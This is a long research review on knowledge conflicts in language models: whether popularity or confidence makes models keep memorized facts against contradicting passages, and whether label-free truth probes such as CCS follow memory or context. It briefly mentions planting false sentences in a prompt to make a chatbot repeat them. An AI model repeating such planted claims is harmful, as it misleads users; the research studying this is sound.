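# Fact popularity, model confidence and whether label-free truth readouts follow memory or context

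## What are memory, context and a label-free truth readout?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Its developers train it on a huge collection of web pages, books and articles, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The model learns facts as well as grammar and style, because it continues "The capital of Norway is" more accurately if its parameters favour "Oslo". After training, the parameters normally don't change, so newer information has to reach the model through the prompt, the text that a user, or software acting for the user, supplies with each request.

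A model can draw a fact from two places. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, distinguished parametric knowledge, which is stored in the model's parameters during training, from contextual knowledge, which comes from a passage supplied with the question. This report uses plainer words. *Memory* is what a model learned in training and can state with no passage in the prompt, and *context* is the text in the prompt, usually a passage that bears on the question. The two can easily conflict. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of football's World Cup. A model trained while Argentina held the title needs a sentence in the prompt to learn that Spain won the 2026 final. The model should follow the passage in that case, but not when someone has planted a false sentence to get a chatbot to repeat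 it.

### One famous film and one obscure film

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) uses as examples a famous film, *The Dark Knight* by Christopher Nolan, and a little-known one, *Supercock* by Gus Trikonis. The model first gets only the question "Who directed Supercock?", and the name it gives is the *memory answer*. It then gets the same question after a sentence that names the wrong person: "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." Nutter is the *passage answer*, and the question and passage together make a *conflict item*. The famous film goes through the same two steps, with another director's name in place of Nolan's. The model's second reply may repeat the memory answer, switch to the passage answer, or do neither, for instance by naming a third person or declining to choose.

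*Resistance* is the share of conflict items on which the model keeps its memory answer. Longpre and colleagues used a similar measure. They took real passages and replaced every mention of the right answer with another name of the same kind. In one, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. Their "memorization ratio" is the share of original answers among replies that match either the original or the substitute. Because it excludes all other replies, it is usually higher than resistance. If a model gives 30 memory answers, 50 passage answers and 20 others on 100 items, its resistance is 30% and its memorization ratio is 37.5%.

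A model's memory answer can be wrong. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 who directed *The White Suit*, a Serbian film by Lazar Ristovski, it answered Sachin Kundalkar. A model may also have no memory answer at all. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some small models could not name the author of a single book in their test set without help. When such a model repeats the author given in a passage, it isn't overriding a memory, so its low resistance is little evidence of how it handles a conflict. Longpre and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only the questions that a model had answered correctly before the swap. This filter is sensible, but it can remove many questions. Jeripity Venkata put 450 questions to five recent models, whose accuracy with no passage ranged from 40% to 62%. The same filter would discard 38% to 60% of those questions, probably including a larger share of the obscure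 ones.

### Popularity and confidence

Both films come from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that Mallen, Asai and colleagues built to study rarely discussed facts in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). Each question starts as an entry in Wikidata, a public database, with a subject (*The Dark Knight*), a relationship (director) and an object (Christopher Nolan). A fixed template turns the entry into a question, such as "Who was the director of [subj]?" There is one template for each of sixteen relationships, from a person's occupation to a country's capital. Obscure entries far outnumber famous ones in Wikidata, so the sampling gave extra weight to well-known subjects.

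*Popularity* means how often people write or read about an entity or fact. PopQA estimates it from the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Ideally, researchers would count how often the subject appeared in a model's training text, but that requires matching names to entities across billions of words, and companies often keep their training text private. Page views are easy to collect. In Jeripity Venkata's sample, the least popular third of the subjects had 27 to 373 views a month, and the most popular third had 2,893 to 492,490.

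Page views are a rough measure of popularity. They change over time, and Mallen and colleagues themselves call them one possible definition. They are also counted per subject, not per fact, so who directed a film and who wrote it get the same score even if far more has been written about one of those facts. Fouilhé and colleagues instead used the frequency of a name in a mixed collection of web, Wikipedia and news text, which measures how often the name is written rather than how often people read about it.

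The main finding from PopQA in 2022 was that models recall facts about popular entities better. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular entities. An open model with 20 billion parameters answered 16% of those 4,000 correctly, and most of the gain from larger models came on popular subjects. One exception was questions about which country something is in, where accuracy showed no trend with popularity, apparently because a model can often guess the answer from the name alone.

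Those are old models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones and separated storing a fact from recalling it. To test storage, they gave a model the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears and checked whether it could supply the answer. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions about the same fact, in different phrasings and in both directions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it answered without first reasoning at length, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. A model may therefore store an obscure fact in its parameters but fail to recall it when asked. By the definition above, such a fact does not count as memory, though it might still leave a trace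 inside the model. Rarity also hurts recall outside Wikipedia. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references and got more accurate ones on topics with a larger literature.

*Confidence* is how strongly a model favours its memory answer before it sees the passage. One can measure it from the probability the model assigns to that answer, or by asking the same question many times and checking how much the replies differ in meaning, which is called semantic entropy. Confidence is a property of one model, unlike popularity, which is how much attention a subject gets in the world. A model can have low confidence about a popular fact, although *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) starts from the natural expectation that models are more certain about popular facts. For example,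 a famous country's head of government changes every few years, so the training text contains several answers to a very popular question, and a model may spread its probability across them.

### Reading truth from inside the model

The evidence so far has come from what the model writes, but evidence can also come from its *activations*. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and its activations are the long lists of numbers that represent each word or piece of a word at each layer. Engineers didn't assign meanings to these numbers, but a simple calculation can often recover information from them.

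A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads one chosen property from a model's activations, which are lists of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score, for example between 0 and 1. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far along that direction a statement lies. Finding the weights usually requires labels. People mark a few thousand statements true or false, and a fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels.

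A *label-free truth readout* classifies statements as true or false using the model alone, with no true/false labels for fitting. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known one, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS uses *contrast pairs*, which give the same question with opposite answers, such as "Did Gus Trikonis direct Supercock? Yes" and "Did Gus Trikonis direct Supercock? No". Whatever the correct answer is, one half of the pair must be true and the other false. CCS trains a probe on the model's activations at the end of each half. It first subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the probe does not simply learn to tell the two words apart. It then trains the probe to give the two halves opposite and confident scores.

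Film credits are useful for testing label-free readouts because they are easy to check, but the readouts are intended for questions where people cannot supply reliable labels. Burns and colleagues argued that a model trained to imitate human writing may reproduce human errors, and that one trained to please human raters may learn to make errors they cannot detect. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, also have tasks beyond human capability in mind.

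Labels for physics answers are already sometimes unreliable. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty and graduate researchers re-examine answers that standard benchmarks had scored as wrong. On three benchmarks built from public exercises, the experts traced 148 of 152 such cases to faulty questions, reference solutions or grading, and only four to the model. Many of these cases arose because grading software failed to recognise an equivalent formula, which has little to do with the limits of human knowledge. On the undergraduate benchmark, though, the fault lay in the question or the reference solution in 18 of the 22 cases. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of 50 unpublished research problems, each typically about a day's work or less for a world expert. An automated analysis of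 the answers after the final runs still found two problems whose wording left conventions open, and the grading key allows for the different choices that the AI systems made. People could still correct the marking in these cases by checking it again, but the argument for label-free readouts is that at some point they will not be able to.

A readout's result and the model's answer are separate measurements, and they may differ. Burns and colleagues placed a series of questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, which lowered the accuracy of one model's output from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

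A readout is not always steadier than the model's spoken verdicts. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a linear readout fitted with labels on the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" It scored 0.815, measured by how often it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When "correct" was changed to "incorrect" in the question, the same readout fell to 0.650, about as low as the model's spoken verdicts at 0.665. Removing the directions in the activations that vary with the wording of the instruction, which were found without labels, restored it to 0.802. The information was still in the activations, but the original readout had partly tracked how the model was supposed to reply. A disagreement between the readout and the spoken verdict does not by itself show which one is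 wrong.

### The split hypothesis and its rivals

We can put the sentence about David Nutter in front of both halves of the contrast pair about Trikonis. The readout follows memory if it scores the "Yes" half as true, and the passage if it scores the "No" half as true. We do the same for the famous film, with a question about Nolan. The *split* hypothesis is that a label-free readout follows memory on popular facts and the passage on obscure ones. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in spoken answers. The three rival hypotheses predict different results for these two films.

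| Hypothesis | Did Nolan direct *The Dark Knight*? | Did Trikonis direct *Supercock*? |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Yes | No |
| Always memory | Yes | Yes |
| Always passage | No | No |
| Neither | Depends on something else | Depends on something else |

Two films cannot decide between these, of course. The hypotheses concern how often each result occurs over many conflict items.

A readout meant to recover what a model knows, whatever the prompt contains, would ideally always follow memory. It could also plausibly always follow the passage, since the activations at the end of a prompt depend on everything before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which an earlier sentence could affect a probe's verdict on a later one. The model might treat whatever the prompt asserts as true, in which case the readout would follow the passage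 for both films. Or it might rely on its own degree of belief in the earlier sentence. A false claim about *The Dark Knight* would then have little effect, while the model might have no firm belief about a claim concerning *Supercock*, so the readout could follow memory for the first film and the passage for the second.

The remaining possibility, that a readout follows neither memory nor context, deserves serious attention because label-free methods are not trained on examples labelled true or false. Canavan and colleagues tried several such methods on politicians' statements and found that most sorted them by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. Schouten and colleagues found that probe scores also changed when the preceding sentence was irrelevant. A second contrast pair, on whether David Nutter directed *Supercock*, helps to detect this. A readout that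 follows memory should give "No" and one that follows the passage should give "Yes", each the reverse of its answer for Trikonis. A readout that gives "Yes" for both men follows neither source.

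## Do models hold on to popular facts more firmly when a passage contradicts them?

Usually they do, but the difference between popular and obscure facts ranges from zero to more than 60 percentage points. Its size depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, and whether the model has already given its own answer.

### Capital cities

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others. They put each false pairing in front of a question, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", which gave 62,992 prompts. They ran these on OpenAI's GPT-2 and on Pythia, a family of small open models. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each country's name occurs in its 210 million documents instead of relying on page views. They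 sorted the countries into ten groups, from the rarest names to the most frequent.

The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the models answered with its real capital. Larger models also gave the real capital more often, first for the most frequent countries and then, as the models grew, for rarer ones.

Yu and colleagues linked this pattern to recall by experimenting on the internals of one model, the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia. One of its 384 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a prompt to later ones, pushed the model towards the remembered capital. When the researchers reversed and weakened that head's contribution, the share of answers taken from the passage rose from 26% to 86%, and the share from memory fell from 43% to 4%. The difference between frequent and rare countries also disappeared. The same adjustment did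 not work on facts about other subjects, and the head seemed to handle mainly geographical words, so it is probably not a general switch between memory and context.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 31 models and 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They added larger versions of Pythia and two newer families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3. They counted a model as supporting the 2023 result if its resistance rose fairly steadily with a country's frequency (a rank correlation of at least 0.3) and was at least 5 points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Seventeen models met both conditions. Another seven gave weaker support, six showed no clear trend, and one showed a slight trend in the opposite direction.

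The table shows resistance at the two ends of the scale for six of the models. "Base" models were trained only to predict text, while "Instruct" models were then also trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most frequent tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% |
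| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% |

Among the models without a clear trend, Qwen3-14B almost never kept its memory answer for any group of countries, so there was hardly any resistance for frequency to affect. Ministral-3 Instruct 14B's resistance jumped to 91% in the second-rarest tenth and stayed high from there, which left little room for a further rise. It is harder to explain why resistance did not rise with frequency in Qwen3-Base-14B, where it was between 21% and 32% in every group and had plenty of room to move in either direction.

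Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that Qwen3 may know even rarely mentioned countries well, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), against 300 billion for Pythia. The other is that general word counts may be a poor guide to Qwen3's training text. The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were trained on the same 36 trillion tokens and all showed a clear frequency effect. Size and training together might explain it if a large enough model learns all 218 capitals thoroughly. Even a small country is well documented compared with a film like *Supercock*, so a flat result for capitals may not extend to more obscure facts.

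### Wording can matter more than frequency

All of those figures come from prompts in a question-and-answer format. Fouilhé and colleagues also kept the false sentence and changed the question after it. With the original format, Qwen3-14B preferred the real capital on none of 2,000 prompts. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead, it did so on 95%. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%, while GPT-2 models changed by at most 16 points. The paper's abstract gives the largest change as 80 points, but its detailed results show 95.

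Such swings are larger than the frequency effect in any of the 31 models. They also make the flat results for Qwen3 less informative, because the frequency comparison used only the question-and-answer format, where Qwen3-14B preferred the real capital close to 0% of the time. With the plain ending "The capital of Poland is", it preferred the real capital 71% of the time, which would leave room for a frequency effect to appear.

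How often models follow the passage also depends on how it presents the false claim. Stating the false capital twice brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% passage answers. On a wider set of facts, including book authors and company founders, replacing the single false sentence with a fluent paragraph of about 120 tokens increased passage answers in all 31 models, including from 39% to 97% in Qwen3-Base-8B.

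Later training can also increase or decrease a model's resistance to a contradicting passage. On capitals, instruction training increased the Ministral-3 models' answers from memory by an average of 41 points, while the corresponding training reduced Qwen3's by 10. It is therefore risky to predict one model's behavior from another's, even when both know the same facts.

### What changes once the model has answered

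Jeripity Venkata tested five commercial and open models in May 2026 on 450 PopQA questions, 150 from each third of the popularity range. In the simplest condition, the prompt gave a false sentence, like the one about David Nutter, followed by the question. In a second condition, the model first answered the question with no passage. That answer stayed in the conversation as the model's own turn, and the next message gave the false sentence and repeated the question.

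In a third condition, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of replies that gave the passage's answer, for the least popular, middle and most popular thirds in that order.

| Model | Passage alone | After its own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 / 98.7 / 98.7 | 95.3 / 88.0 / 71.7 | 11.8 / 3.0 / 0 |
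| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 97.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 86.0 / 71.0 | 11.8 / 0 / 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 98.7 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 97.3 / 94.5 | 11.8 / 3.0 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 96.7 / 94.0 | 64.4 / 52.0 / 43.4 | 76.5 / 72.7 / 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 87.3 / 72.0 | 84.6 / 78.7 / 53.8 | 55.9 / 39.4 / 27.3 |

Given only the passage, four of the models almost always repeated its false answer, however popular the subject. A single sentence made Claude name the wrong director of a famous film nearly every time. Only Llama repeated false answers noticeably less often when the subject was popular.

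After the model had given its own answer, popularity made a difference of 21 to 31 points in every model except Gemini. Jeripity Venkata also fitted a statistical model using actual page views instead of three groups, and found that the odds of following the passage fell by 31% to 40% for each 2.7-fold increase in page views. Gemini's effect was significant in that analysis but not when replies that gave neither answer counted as a separate outcome, so the evidence of an effect in Gemini is weak.

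The second condition added both an earlier answer in the model's own turn and a warning of the conflict, since the later message began with "New source disagrees". Another version put the model's answer in the user's message instead ("You said...") and left out the warning. In that version, GPT-5.5 still followed the passage on 98.7% of the most popular subjects, compared with 71.0% after its own turn. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the model having made the earlier statement itself. That may be right, but the warning could account for some of the drop.

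The result also may not reflect resistance from memory, because once a model has answered, its memory answer is in the prompt and it can copy it from there. The own-knowledge condition avoids this because the prompt contains only the false answer. DeepSeek and Llama still followed the passage far less on popular subjects in that condition, by 37 and 29 percentage points, which suggests that memory contributes to the pattern. The other three models followed too few passages for their differences to mean much. Claude's rate, for example, fell from 11.8% (4 of 34 replies) to zero (0 of 33).

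The own-knowledge instruction had a larger effect than popularity. When the prompt instead said to answer only from the document, every model did so on at least 91% of the questions at each level of popularity. Gemini had hardly resisted the passage after giving its own answer, but when told to rely on its own knowledge, it followed the passage on only a few questions. It could evidently recall many of the right answers but followed the passage by default.

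A model can have a low rate of passage answers without being highly resistant, because it may give neither answer. DeepSeek did this in 25.5% of its replies after its own turn, often by hedging. These replies were spread fairly evenly across the three popularity groups, so they do not explain the difference between the groups, but they mean DeepSeek kept its memory answer on only about a fifth of the questions.

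### How a ceiling hides a difference

The lone-passage results don't establish that popularity affects Claude and GPT-5.5 only after they have answered, because a model that follows nearly every passage would produce the same results even if popularity had a substantial effect on it.

Claude followed the lone passage so often that the experiment cannot distinguish a fairly strong effect of popularity from none. It followed 100% of passages about obscure subjects and 98.7% of those about popular ones, a difference of two replies. If popularity cut the odds of following a passage to a quarter of their value, a model that followed 99.5% of the obscure passages would still follow 98% of the popular ones, a difference of about two replies in 150. The same effect would be easy to see in a model that followed 85% of the obscure passages, because its rate would fall to 59% for the popular ones.

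The same applies when nearly all answers come from memory, as with Qwen3-14B under the "Of course" wording (95%). A useful comparison needs a prompt on which the model follows the passage only some of the time. Researchers can find one by changing the wording or the instruction, as long as they use the same prompt for popular and obscure facts.

### How missing memories imitate yielding

Models lack a memorized answer more often on obscure questions. That alone can make them follow the passage more often on those questions than on popular ones, even if they are equally likely to keep any answer they have memorized.

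A model can follow passages about popular facts less often simply because it knows more of those facts, even if it holds on to every fact it knows equally firmly. For example, a model might always follow the passage when it doesn't know the answer and follow it half the time when it does. If it knows 20% of the obscure answers and 80% of the popular ones, it will follow 90% of the obscure passages and 60% of the popular ones. That 30-point difference is about as large as Llama's after its own answer.

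Small models can follow a passage without using its meaning. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the false sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London" and checked whether the model preferred the named city to the true capital. The smallest Pythia, with 160 million parameters, preferred the named city 97% of the time, compared with 96% without the "not". It was apparently repeating a name it had just seen. Pythia-12B did use the "not", and its preference for the named city fell from 51% to 9%.

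The filter that Longpre and colleagues used was not strict enough to remove this problem, because their models answered with the original passage in view and may have read some of the correct answers from it. Their main model had a memorization ratio of 27.1% on questions whose answers had also appeared in the training questions, but only 1.5% on questions with new answers. The model may have held on to familiar answers more firmly, but with this filter it's also possible that it had no memory of most of the new ones.

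Some of the popularity effect seems to remain after accounting for capitals the model had not learned. Pythia-1.4B could complete at least 85% of the capitals when no false sentence was present. With one present, it gave the real capital for 67% of prompts about the most frequent countries, 11% for the rarest and 39% on average. If it had given the real capital 67% of the time for every country whose capital it could complete, an average of 39% would mean that it could not complete about 42% of the capitals. It actually failed to complete at most 15%. This calculation is rough because the two tests used different wording, but the gap between 42% and 15% is large.

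Llama's results point the same way, but less strongly. In the version where the user's message quoted the model's earlier answer, Jeripity Venkata found that Llama followed the passage on 56.6% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 83.0% of the rest. If only correctness mattered, the rate for any group of questions should fall between those two figures. For the most popular third, it was 52.7%, slightly lower than expected even if Llama had known every answer in that group. With 150 questions, a shortfall of four points could be chance. The other four models followed the passage about as often whether they had been right or wrong, although three of them followed it almost every time, which left little room for a difference.

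A popularity comparison restricted to questions that each model answers correctly without a passage would settle the matter. Jeripity Venkata lists correctness among the factors that the main analysis left out.

### The name in the passage

An experiment on popularity has to account for how popular two names are, the one the question is about and the one the passage gives as the answer. Yu and colleagues found that a false capital was less likely to replace the real one in a model's answer when the false capital's name was more frequent, whichever country the question was about. For example, a false claim that a country's capital was Beijing replaced the real capital less often than one naming Palikir, the capital of Micronesia.

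Longpre and colleagues had found the reverse when the answers were people's names. They divided the people in Wikidata into five equal groups by page views, and replaced the original answer in the same passage with a name from each group. Their model, a version of Google's T5 trained to answer questions from passages, was more likely to answer with the substitute if that person was popular. If the person was obscure, it more often gave the original answer or a third one. Popularity made less difference when the original answer had not appeared in the training questions.

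The tasks differ enough that both results could be right. Beijing is strongly associated with China, so a sentence that makes it the capital of Poland contradicts two well-known facts, while a famous person can plausibly appear in many passages. T5's training also favored familiar kinds of answers, and an obscure name may have been harder for it to produce. Neither study tested these explanations.

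The plausibility of the false answers can also distort the comparison between popular and obscure subjects. Some of the false answers that Jeripity Venkata drew at random were absurd. In one, Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king who lived nearly 4,000 years ago, was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. In another, a man who died in 1954 was the director of the television series *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008. A model is more likely to notice the absurdity if it knows something about the subject, and it usually knows more about popular subjects. It could then reject the passage without firmly remembering the correct answer.

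Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone passage. The popularity effect after Llama's own answer then shrank by about half on a standard measure of association, from 0.34 to 0.16, but was still statistically significant. This is a severe test because Llama had answered most of those 60 questions correctly at the start, so removing them took out real resistance along with the absurd cases.

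### Facts that change

How often a fact changes may matter more than how popular it is. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) took questions from PopQA and counted how many times people had edited each fact in Wikidata. It tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each and scored how far a passage shifted the distribution of a model's answers.

For Llama 2, the correlation between this score and the number of edits was -0.27, so passages had less effect on facts that had changed more often. The correlation with the subject's popularity was much weaker and positive, at 0.10, so answers about popular subjects shifted slightly more. In an analysis that combined several factors, passages had less effect when the answer was more popular, with a coefficient of -0.05 for answer popularity and -0.08 for edits. All the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation.

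Marjanović and colleagues suggest that facts that change often are harder to update than one might expect, because a passage has to overcome all of the competing answers from the training text.

The models' lack of knowledge is a serious problem for this dataset. Without a passage, they answered only 7% to 13% of the questions correctly. Half of the passages were also unaltered and gave the true answer. A model therefore counted as "persuaded" even if it did not know who had directed a film and learned the name from a correct passage. Llama 2 was persuaded in 78% of cases with stable facts and 61% with changing ones, but these figures combine cases in which the model learned something new, corrected a mistake or gave up a correct answer.

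Jeripity Venkata compared the same two factors in the five newer models and found the opposite, that popularity predicted resistance and the number of edits did not. However, this comparison counted edits to everything Wikidata records about a subject, not just to the fact in question. The questions were also mostly about stable facts, such as a film's director or a book's author, for which an edit rarely means that anything in the world has changed. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the number of edits doesn't matter for facts that do change, such as who holds an office.

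*Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, a replication presented at a 2026 conference, repeated the experiments from DynamicQA and from MULAN, a second study of changing facts, on models of several sizes. The results depended strongly on the dataset, which is another reason for caution. MULAN's findings held up under both studies' methods, but MULAN's method gave mixed results on the DynamicQA questions.

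### Real documents and familiar names

Most of these experiments use false sentences that researchers wrote or altered. In ordinary use, a conflict more often arises because the model is wrong and the document is right. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this case. The researchers collected questions from six datasets that a model had answered wrongly without help, then gave it a real document containing the correct answer. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and was then given a passage with the correct answer, cholera.

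The three main models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases across models and datasets. They switched to a different wrong answer about a fifth of the time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* similarly concludes that artificial data exaggerate how often models reject the context they are given.

Two features of the design made models more likely to follow the documents. Kortukov and colleagues selected wrong answers, which were probably weak memories and guesses. Their prompt also told the model to take its answer directly from the context, much like the instruction that removed nearly all resistance in the 2026 experiment. The results therefore show that models rarely keep a wrong answer under these conditions. They provide little evidence on whether a model would abandon a popular fact that it had right.

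When a model did keep its mistake, the wrong answer often appeared somewhere in the document. For example, a model asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show answered Beyoncé, and gave the same answer after reading that Coldplay had headlined the show with Beyoncé as a guest. In Llama 2, the wrong answer was in the document in 32% to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases. Kortukov and colleagues then added the wrong answer to every prompt, after the words "Unrelated text". On one dataset, this raised the share of mistakes that Llama 2 kept from 0.4% to 12.0%.

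This supports the earlier worry about conversations that contain the model's own answer. Mentioning the memory answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, even when the prompt marks the mention as irrelevant. An experiment that compares popular and obscure facts should therefore include the memory answer in all prompts or in none.

Familiarity can also affect a model's answers in ways other than making it keep a remembered answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics. They then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the structure of the text and the reasoning each question required. Nine models read both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on the original version and 92.3% on the invented one. On reasoning questions whose answers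 changed with the replacements, all nine models did significantly worse on the invented version, by 6.5 to 8.1 points.

The models' wrong answers seldom matched the real-world answer; on the reasoning questions, 1.0% to 3.2% did. Unfamiliar names seem to have made the text harder to work with. This does not directly test whether models resist a passage that contradicts what they know, because a document about an invented space programme is unlikely to prompt a model to recall the Apollo landings.

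The researchers got closer to a real conflict by replacing only some of the names and numbers, so that false statements appeared alongside familiar ones. The models' accuracy fell as the share of replacements approached half, then partly recovered as the text became entirely fictitious.

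## Is it popularity or confidence that makes a fact resist?

Confidence is the better-supported explanation, and popularity probably works partly through it. When people write a lot about a subject, it appears more often in the training text. This tends to make a model more confident about facts on that subject, and a more confident model keeps its answer more often when a passage contradicts it. But popularity could also have a separate effect, such as helping a model detect that a passage is absurd.

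If confidence rather than popularity makes a fact resist contradictory context, tests of label-free readouts that sort facts by page views will put some facts in the wrong group.

### Where the two explanations disagree

Popularity and confidence usually rise together, so for most facts it is hard to tell which one makes a model keep its memory answer. It is easier to tell when the model is unsure about a popular subject or sure about an obscure one. In the table, "keeps" means the model more often gives its memory answer, and "follows" means it more often gives the passage's answer.

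| Question | Popularity and confidence | If only confidence matters | If only popularity matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed *The Dark Knight*? | Popular, sure | Keeps | Keeps |
| How many points did the basketball star Paige Bueckers score in one tournament final? | Popular, unsure | Follows | Keeps |
| What is the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese comet hunter? | Obscure, sure | Keeps | Follows |
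| In which year did a census count 35 people in the Iranian village of Lukhi? | Obscure, unsure | Follows | Follows |

The second column is a guess about a typical model, and another model might have high confidence in the basketball score and low confidence about Seki. If both variables matter, the two middle rows should fall between the outer ones.

### Four ways to measure confidence

**Answer-token probability.** A model writes in tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers ask the question with no passage and average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use the geometric mean, which for an answer of T tokens is

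(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Suppose the three tokens of a name have probabilities of 0.5, 0.95 and 0.99. Their geometric mean is 0.78, even though the model's choice of person, made at the first token, had a probability of only 0.5. The other two tokens were easy to predict after the first, so they raise the average and obscure the model's uncertainty about the person.

Long answers cause the opposite problem. One version of Mistral-7B answered in sentences of about ten tokens, and only 13 of its wrong answers averaged 0.95 or more. The version it came from answered in about three tokens and had 186 such answers. The difference came largely from ordinary words like "the" and "official", which have many alternatives and so lower the average. When Huang and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.80, the wordier version had more confident errors, 1,473 against 1,341.

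Some companies don't release their models' token probabilities. For those models, *When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement across samples. It records the model's answer with randomness turned off, then asks the same question 16 times with some randomness and counts how often the replies match that answer.

Agreement is easy to confuse with recall, which here is the share of 32 sampled answers that are correct. If a model answered "St. Louis" 28 times when asked which city hosted the 1904 Olympics, its recall would be 87.5%. Unlike recall, agreement can be measured without knowing the right answer, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has perfect agreement and zero recall.

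Agreement also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. In a test, Mistral-7B repeated its confident errors 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, 68% at 0.7 and 44% at 1.0.

**Semantic entropy.** This also starts from repeated samples, but it groups them by meaning, so "Nolan" and "Christopher Nolan" count as the same answer. A simple version treats the share of samples in each group, pᵢ, as its probability and calculates

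H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy of ten sampled answers is 0 if they all share one meaning, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if each has a different meaning. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* describes this entropy as a measure of conflict within a model's memory. However, a model trained on several competing answers can get the same score as a model trained on none.

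**Stated confidence.** The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. This works with any model, but the rating is itself generated text, and a short scale loses detail. In the experiment described below, Gemini rated its confidence 5 in 91% of its replies.

### Surer answers resist more often

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested the link between confidence and resistance with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, years, names and places. Each question came with a document that contained the answer. They altered the answer by different amounts, such as by multiplying a dose by 0.1 to 10 or moving a year by up to a century. Three of the six models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, supplied token probabilities. For these models, the researchers sorted the questions into ten bands by the probability the model assigned to its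 answer without the document, and measured how often the model followed the document in each band.

In all six subject areas, the models followed the document less often when their own answer had been more probable. The slopes of the fitted lines ranged from -0.1 to -0.45, so raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the rate of following the document by 4 to 18 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues did not measure popularity, so the more probable answers may also have been about better-known subjects. When they encouraged GPT-4 to use reasonable judgment instead of sticking to the document, it followed the document less often, and that rate fell more steeply as its confidence rose.

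Zhou and colleagues used questions from the same collection but sorted them by how often a model recalled the right year. When the model almost always recalled it, it soon stopped following the passage as the false year moved further from the true one. When it rarely or never recalled the year, it still followed the passage more than 70% of the time, even with the largest errors. Missing memories could again explain part of this difference.

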